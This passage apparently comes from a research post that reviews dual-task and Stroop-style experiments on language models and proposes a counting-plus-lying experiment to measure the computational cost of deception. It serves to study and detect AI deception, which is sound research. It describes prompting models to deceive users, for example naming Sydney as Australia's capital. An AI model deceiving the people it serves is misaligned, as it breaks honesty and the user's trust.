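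They also tested three open models that had to answer immediately. This version comes closest to making two tasks compete within a single forward pass, but the models solved at most 7% of the row and grid problems, so they were hardly doing a second task. The controls alone reduced the capacity of Qwen3.6-35B to 56% and 52% of its normal level, so extra text before the sequence can evidently nearly halve a model's capacity even when it gives the model no real work to do.

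### Second tasks when the model can write first

Other experiments used more familiar second tasks but made it easier for models to separate the tasks. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) asked five open models to solve a problem while remembering three words, counting every "the" in the prompt, or multiplying 34 by 26 "in your head". The table gives the models' average accuracy on the main problem.

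| Main problem | No second task | Remember words | Count "the" | Multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problem | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Chain of facts | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogy with a hidden rule | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B solved 58.5% of the word problems when given them alone but 73.0% while remembering three words. A shortage of capacity cannot explain this improvement, which is not visible in the averages. In the other four models, average accuracy on those problems fell from 95.8% to 92.4% with the memory task and to about 89% with either of the other two tasks.

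The models had to give a short explanation before the final answer, so they could work through the main problem in tokens. The three words they had to remember stayed in the prompt, so the models could retrieve them through attention at the end without keeping them active throughout. Gupta and colleagues scored only the main answer, so a model that kept its accuracy may not have done the second task properly. The prompts without a second task were also shorter, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the added instruction rather than from doing the second task.

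Gupta and colleagues trained a small network to detect load directly from a model's activations, which could replace the second task. They used five ways of making a prompt harder to process, one of which was adding a second task. The network distinguished prompts with a second task from those without one almost perfectly when it had been trained on such prompts. When trained only on the other four kinds of load, it scored 0.458, where 0.5 is chance. Four pairs of examples raised the score to 0.971. The network had apparently learned to recognise particular kinds of prompt, so applying it to lies would require training it on lies. It might then detect the instruction to lie instead of any load that lying causes.

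*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) has a better control for added text. It adapted a psychological test in which people check sums while memorising words. The prompts alternated the words of a sentence with the parts of a sum, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender", and then asked whether the bartender had blended the cocktail. The model solved the sums in one condition, ignored them in another, and saw the sentence without them in a third.

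For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences tended to widen more when the models solved the sums than when they ignored them. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did worse when the sums were present, whether or not they had to solve them. For those four models, comparing only with the plain sentences would have made the effect of jumbled text look like the effect of a second task.

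The two versions with sums still differed in more than the arithmetic. Only the prompt to solve the sums included an instruction to prioritize accuracy on them over the question about the sentence, and that instruction could lower comprehension by itself. That prompt also required the model to write out the sums before answering yes or no, so the model could finish the arithmetic in earlier forward passes.

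Emura and Sugawara gave people a simpler version of the task and kept the data from 14 of them. Accuracy on implausible sentences was 92% without sums, 84% with sums to ignore and 75% with sums to solve. Nearly half of the 17-point drop therefore came from the presence of the sums alone. The sample was too small for a statistical test.

Under load, some models answered as if the sentence had described the more familiar event. If a model told to lie also falls back on the familiar answer, it should tell the truth more often under load. The effect of the load would then appear as failed lies, even if the model did well on the second task.

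Formatting rules are a less obvious second task, because the model must follow them throughout its answer. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested three models on benchmark questions with and without a rule such as "avoid commas" or "write in capital letters".

| Questions | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, without and with a rule | 88.8%, 88.9% | 92.2%, 91.5% | 91.1%, 90.7% |
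| MMLU, without and with a rule | 82.2%, 76.5% | 77.8%, 68.4% | 81.1%, 71.3% |
| One arithmetic problem, without and with a rule | 93.3%, 85.9% | 87.8%, 84.4% | 94.4%, 83.3% |
| Three arithmetic problems, with a rule | 26.7% | 76.7% | 64.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems, with a rule | 53.7% | 77.8% | 61.1% |

Mittal highlights a fall in o4-mini's accuracy from 93% to 27%, but this compares one problem without a formatting rule to three problems with the rule. On a single problem, adding the rule lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. There is no result for three problems without the rule, so the share of the larger fall due to formatting is unknown. Simple overload also does not explain well why o4-mini scored higher on five problems than on three.

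Automatic marking may account for part of the 6- to 10-point loss on MMLU. The marking program searched for a phrase such as "The answer is (B)" and, if it found none, for a capital letter from A to D. Two of the 15 kinds of rule required an answer entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case, which could easily cause marking errors. The program ignored case when marking the trivia questions, and accuracy on those hardly changed.

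In this experiment, too, the models could write before giving a final answer. o4-mini is a reasoning model, and responses to a single arithmetic problem with a rule averaged 317 tokens. The results matter to anyone who combines instructions in a prompt, but they are weak evidence that tasks compete within a forward pass.

Rules that forbid something resemble lying most. In tests with up to five rules at once, the models avoided forbidden words 99% to 100% of the time, while o4-mini and DeepSeek highlighted the required number of sections only 71% to 77% of the time. Avoiding a word therefore seems easy even when a model has other rules to follow. However, a forbidden word is seldom the most probable answer, whereas the truth is the most probable answer when a model has to lie about a familiar fact.

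### Holding back a dominant answer

In the Stroop task, a person sees the name of one colour printed in another, such as "red" in blue ink, and has to name the ink colour. Reading is so habitual that the word interferes with the answer. This makes the task a close analogue of suppressing the truth, although the conflict arises within one task rather than between two performed at once.

Models are more prone to this interference than people are. In *CogBattery* (2026), models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when the word and the ink color matched to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. Models answered with the word instead of the ink color in 37.6% of the conflicting cases, compared with 4.2% for people. The gap was smaller for models with at least 27 billion parameters. In a go/no-go task, none of the nine models of that size responded when it should have stayed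 silent, while people did so 21.4% of the time. Withholding an answer may therefore be easier for a model than replacing it.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) applied the idea to word meanings. The prompt gave a familiar word a temporary new meaning, which the model had to use later. In the comparison condition, the model chose between the same two answers, but the word had no familiar meaning that favoured the wrong one. All 11 model settings showed interference, and it was greater when the model normally preferred the wrong answer more strongly.

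By analogy, lying about a very well-known fact should be harder than lying about an obscure one. Interference in this experiment could also occur when a model answered correctly, so a study of lying should record the probabilities of the true and false answers as well as the model's answer.

Instructing a model to suppress an answer can lower its accuracy. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that process images with the question "What color is the word in this image?" The models were less accurate when the prompt explicitly told them to ignore the written word than when a shorter prompt didn't mention it. The paper suggests that mentioning the word may draw attention to it. If so, "Do not say Canberra" could be harder to follow than "Say something false", even when the resulting lie is the same.

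The Stroop task differs from lying in three ways. A model can name the ink colour without using the word, but to lie reliably it has to work out the true answer so that it can avoid it. The ink colour is also the correct answer, so an honest model has no reason to resist the instruction. The competing word is in the prompt, whereas a model lying about the capital of Australia has to recall the answer from its weights. A large Stroop effect therefore shows that models can have difficulty overriding a dominant answer, but it can't be used to estimate how much computation lying takes.

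### Making lying one of the two tasks

None of these experiments made lying one of the two tasks. An experiment that did could combine a question about a familiar fact, such as the capital of Australia, with an unrelated count. The question would offer only Canberra and Sydney, so that every condition had one acceptable answer. The researcher would word the instructions so that they had the same number of tokens in each condition.

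| Condition | Instruction | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Tell the user which city is the capital | Canberra |
| Lie | Deceive the user about which city is the capital | Sydney |
| Matched control | Tell the user which city is not the capital | Sydney |

The second task would be to count a row of identical letters, long enough that the model counts it correctly about nine times in ten. The model would do each task alone and both together. When it only had to count, the prompt would still contain the other task's question, with the answer printed, so that a difference in prompt length could not cause a drop in counting accuracy.

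The researcher would turn reasoning off and allow only the two answers as output, but the answers would still come from different forward passes. If the city comes first, the model has already written "Sydney" by the time it produces the count, so it may have little computation left to do for the lie. If the count comes first, the model may be preparing the lie while it produces the count. The researcher should therefore use each order in half the trials and report the two halves separately.

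A stricter version would require the model to give both answers with a single letter, for example A for Canberra and an even count, B for Canberra and an odd count, C for Sydney and an even count, and D for Sydney and an odd count. The model would then have to compute both answers in one pass. Matching the pair to a letter is an extra task, but it is the same in every condition.

A model told to deceive might also lie about the count, and its wrong answer would look like a loss of capacity. To help detect this, the prompt should say that the count must be correct, and some trials should use rows of only three letters. Counting three letters should leave plenty of capacity, so a model that miscounts them more often when it lies is probably extending the lie to the second task.

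### How a six-point cost becomes one point

Suppose that the model counts correctly in 90% of trials when it tells the truth, 84% when it lies and 85% in the matched control. These numbers are invented. Lying appears to cost 6 points, but 5 of them also appear when the model openly names the city that isn't the capital. The part attributable to deception is

accuracy in the matched control − accuracy when lying = 85% − 84% = 1 point

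Accuracy on the count alone could also understate how much computation the lie requires. Suppose that the lie succeeds in 98% of trials on its own and 90% with the count, while success in the matched control falls only from 98% to 97%. Adding the count then reduces success by 7 percentage points more for the lie than for the control, a difference that accuracy on the count would not reveal. Discarding the failed lies before the analysis would hide this difference and leave only the trials in which the model performed best.

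A difference of 1 point is hard to detect. With 1,000 independent trials in each condition, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2.2 to 4.2 points. Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take more than 20,000 trials per condition, compared with about 490 for the raw difference of 6 points. Fewer trials would be needed if every condition used the same questions and rows, because the answers could be compared in pairs.

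Measuring counting capacity instead of accuracy would have the same problem. Given the variation between Dai and Fan's repeated measurements of counting alone, five measurements per condition would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 9 items out of 95 in Claude, or about 85 out of 357 in Gemini. Smaller differences would need more measurements.

The most informative result would be a gap in counting accuracy that grows with the length of the row. If lying uses capacity that counting also needs, accuracy should be similar for lies and the matched control on short rows, then diverge as the count approaches the model's limit. A gap of the same size on three letters as on thirty would suggest spill-over or a confusing instruction. If no gap appeared even near the limit, lying might still take extra computation, but it would have to use capacity that counting doesn't need.
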